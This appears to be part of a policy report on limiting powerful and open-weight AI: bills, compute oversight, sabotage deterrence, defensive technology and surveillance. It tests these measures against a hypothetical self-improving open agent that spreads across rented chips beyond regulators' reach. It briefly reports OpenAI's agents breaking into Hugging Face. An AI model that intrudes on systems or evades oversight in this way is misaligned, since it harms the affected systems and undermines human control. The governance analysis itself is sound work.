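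### Banning superintelligence

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarise a bill that would permanently forbid superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it.

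The bill's definition covers systems that someone can "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, so a published model might itself count if an ordinary scaffold could turn it into a banned system. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the ability to automate AI research. Because the ban covers possession, it would legally apply to copies that people already have, although the authorities would still need to find them.

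Reason objects that the sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers. If the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. A supporter might accept this, since the bill is meant to pause advanced development, but outlawing these models makes the bill much harder to pass. When the sponsors introduced it in September, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought some Republicans might support.

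A ban in one country could also move the work elsewhere. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere, but this would work only if other governments agreed or lacked the chips to build it.

### Rules on releasing weights

A release rule applies at the last point when a developer can still decide against release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal evaluation programme. The text on Congress.wiki defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, so publishing the weights would count as deployment, just as selling access would. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill, puts the threshold at 10^26 training operations.

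A common rule of thumb shows what this threshold would miss. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. One that used 100 billion of them and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need

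6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25 operations,

less than a fifth of the threshold. A developer could release a very capable model of this kind without any evaluation. A lower threshold would catch it, along with many models that pose little danger.

Release rules need the cooperation of every country where somebody trains strong open models. The United States could forbid its own companies to use or host an unapproved Chinese model, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing one. A developer can also restrain itself, as Moonshot did when it filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

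The main American companies have not asked for a ban on open weights. Anthropic, which did not sign the industry's letter in favour of them, said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Willison. It asked for action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Such action would slow developers who rely on the leading companies' models and leave others free to publish their own work.

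In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) proposes the opposite rule, that companies must release the weights of every model they offer to the public. He thinks this would slow AI down, and it might, because companies would earn less from each model and have less to spend on the next. But the rule exempts internal models, so a company could keep its best model for its own research. The rule would also immediately spread the abilities of every model offered to the public.

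### Oversight of chips and data centres

Training a frontier model requires equipment that is hard to hide. An H100 can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. The 18 chips needed to run a compressed Kimi K3 would take about 440 years to perform 10^26 operations, while a site like Horinger, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, would take 36 days. A government that watches only the largest sites can therefore monitor most places where anyone could train a new frontier model.

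Governments could also control the supply of advanced chips, because few companies make them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three bills on the subject, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would make smuggling harder. The Risk Evaluation Act also calls for proposals to monitor hardware and cloud services continuously.

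A more drastic bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. It would also restrict chip exports to countries without similar protections. Existing sites could keep running, so the moratorium would cap computing power in the United States without reducing it.

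Compute oversight requires less trust than an agreement about software, since buildings and power lines are visible in satellite images. But it does little about published models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A criminal group with 18 chips would look like any small business. An agent can also improve its scaffold without training a model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

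### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments may restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain a permanent advantage through superintelligence. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and end with bombing the data centres. No state would try to gain such an advantage because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

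The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is likely to succeed. Suppose a bid for dominance costs a state 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. The bid is worth making unless rivals have at least a 90 percent chance of stopping it. If better methods cut the cost to 2, rivals need a 98 percent chance. They also need to recognise a bid in time, which is hard when the same data centre can run a chatbot business and train a superintelligence. A mistaken attack could start a war, much as a false alarm does in Critch's Flash War.

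MAIM resembles a pivotal act in its methods, but its purpose is to stop any one party from winning. Under MAIM, a project preparing a pivotal act would be the most obvious target, because it would be planning to shut down every other project. This gives the leading project a reason to hold back, or to act secretly and early.

Deterrence can work against a state with a huge data centre because there is somebody to threaten and something to destroy, but neither is true of an anonymous owner with rented chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore pair deterrence with measures to keep chips and dangerous model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They present MAIM as a description of existing relations between powerful states. It therefore needs no new law, but it also includes no agreement on what would trigger an attack.

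### Building defences first

Every measure so far tries to stop someone from having or using powerful AI. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed instead in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* to develop protective technology faster than dangerous technology. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" stands for "defensive", among other things. Anyone can contribute to it without waiting for a treaty. His examples include secure software, better tools for judging what is true, and clean indoor air to reduce the spread of disease.

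Defence is also the only one of these approaches, apart from surveillance, that works against models already in circulation. Once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it, whichever model they use. But repairs take time. Suppose a leading company's model finds a serious flaw, and owners repair 40 percent of the remaining vulnerable computers each month. If open models become able to exploit the flaw *L* months later, the share of computers still vulnerable will be 0.6^*L*.

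| Months before open models catch up | Computers still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 3 | 22% |
| 6 | 5% |
| 10 | Under 1% |

Slowing only the leaders could be dangerous. In the example, if a law delayed closed models by three months and had no effect on open ones, a six-month lag would shrink to three, and more than four times as many computers would be vulnerable when the open models arrived. The danger is reduced because followers who learn from the leaders' models would slow down too. A waiting period like Amodei's also restricts only research into better AI, so a company could use a new model to find and repair flaws in the meantime.

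A slowdown could also give everyone more time to prepare. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said companies might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden", Axios reported. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint, published in June, that includes a national resilience strategy for computing, cybersecurity and protection against biological threats. Governments have begun some of this work, including the NCSC's Cyber Shield.

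In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin went beyond defence and suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI machines would contain a chip that let them run only if three international bodies signed a permission every week. One set of signatures would cover all the machines, so nobody could keep their own running while shutting down a rival's. Machines built without the chip, and those too small for the rule to cover, would keep running.

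### Surveillance and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Defence may not always be possible. Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon by heating sand in a microwave oven. No government could have kept such a weapon away from everyone willing to use it.

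Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them. Herd's massively multipolar world closely fits this condition.

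Bostrom considers whether people could hold back dangerous inventions or change the motives of everyone who might misuse them, but he doubts that either would be enough in general. The remaining options he considers are much stronger policing and global government. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings for signs of danger, and officers look at anything suspicious. Bostrom does not recommend building this system, and he discusses the risk that a tyrant would use it.

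Watching computers instead of people would be less intrusive but would have the same basic problem. A worldwide detector that checked a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each year would produce 1,000 false alarms annually, each of which might lead to a raid or a destroyed machine. To be effective, it would also need access to nearly every computer in every country, including military ones.

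Only broad surveillance could find a published model wherever it runs. It is also the measure whose consequences would be most like those of a pivotal act, because whoever controlled the system could dictate to everyone else. Several governments could share control, as in Critch's process, but each would have to trust the others to see what runs on its own machines. The vulnerable world hypothesis is conditional and does not show that AI is a black ball, and the case for surveillance disappears if defences keep pace.

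### Why nobody can recall a published model

Weights and code are files, and every copy works as well as the original. Deleting 99.9 percent of 10,000 copies would leave ten, and the files could spread again from any one of them. Websites can remove a file, which makes it harder for newcomers to find, but the copies on people's own machines remain. Rules can therefore restrict only later releases, the chips that run the models, and services such as hosting and payment.

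A developer who holds a model back for three months can still publish it afterwards, and if the model proves safe, the public has lost three months of use. Once the model is published, the developer cannot recall the copies if somebody finds a dangerous ability. This favours caution with each release, although many short delays could leave most of the benefits with the companies that can use their own models at once.

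A test before release also measures only what the model can do on the day it is tested. Other people will add better scaffolds, retrain it and remove its refusals. An evaluator would have to estimate how much these changes could add to the model's capabilities over several years.

A published model becomes less dangerous in one respect as it falls behind newer models, because attacks that once worked may fail against improved defences. Supporters of openness also value that nobody can withdraw it, since this prevents a company or government from cutting off a hospital or a dissident.

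### If a self-improving open agent appeared next month

Suppose an anonymous developer publishes an agent in January 2027, built on an open-weight model from 2026. It runs on 18 rented H100s, rewrites its own scaffold and lightly retrains its model, and each version is a little better at producing the next. Within a week, people have downloaded 5,000 copies. Suppose also that every measure to limit the spread is already in force, so that each has its best chance of working.

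| Measure | Does it reach the agent? |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | No. It applies to companies with new frontier models. |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In law, probably yes, because the agent automates AI research. In practice, only where American authorities can find its owners. |
| Rules on releasing weights | No. The original model is already public, and retraining it lightly uses far less than 10^26 operations. |
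| Oversight of large computing sites | Not at first. It could limit later growth. |
| Threatened sabotage | No. There is no state to deter and no large site to attack. |
| Better defences | They do not stop the agent, but they limit the damage it can do. |
| Surveillance of all computers | Yes, if the detector recognises it. |

Whether oversight of large sites would ever help depends on how the agent grows. If its copies doubled their total number of chips every month, they would pass 1,000 in just under six months. A regulator would notice 1,000 chips in one building more easily than 1,000 spread over 56 rented accounts. If cloud companies had to check their customers' identities, they could connect the accounts and close them.

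The agent also could not train a frontier model of its own on 18 chips, so it would have to improve itself through better scaffolds and small changes to its weights. These methods have so far produced limited gains. If the gains shrank with each round, the agent's abilities would level off, and ordinary defences might be enough. If they kept growing without more computing power, only surveillance or the cooperation of its hosts could stop it directly.

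A pivotal act would face much the same problem if it came after the agent's release. Destroying every large data centre would leave groups of 18 chips running, so the act would also have to disable small machines or watch them all indefinitely. An earlier act might have prevented the model's publication, but so might an earlier rule on releases, if every country with a strong AI industry had enforced it. The case therefore counts against any measure that comes too late, mild or drastic. It favours a pivotal act only if the act could happen sooner or reach further than other measures.

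### Too strict or too weak

Some critics think these limits would protect the largest companies from competition. VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that start-ups cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of a $20 billion budget but would be twice the budget of a start-up with $10 million. Sacks also thought the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

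Lawmakers could answer most of this objection by exempting small models. But safety advocates worry about small models too, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. An exemption wide enough to protect start-ups would probably also cover the open agent in the example.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to official approval. People harmed by an AI system could sue the company responsible, so careful developers would pay less. The European Union's new product liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026, but they exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability also requires a defendant who can be found and can pay, and no payment would be enough after a catastrophe. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability and add regulation.

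Other critics think the limits are far too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that Amodei's offer of a 14-day wait amounted to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Mowshowitz accepts much of Amodei's proposed law, but he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks the company's attempt to lead by example encourages others to race.

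Legislation may also be too slow. In the eleven weeks that VandeHei and Allen describe, AI time horizons would have grown by a factor of about 1.6 on METR's trend, while international agreements usually take years. Governments are showing some signs of movement. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help after an accident but would not restrain anyone's development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, though the pact is still only a proposal.
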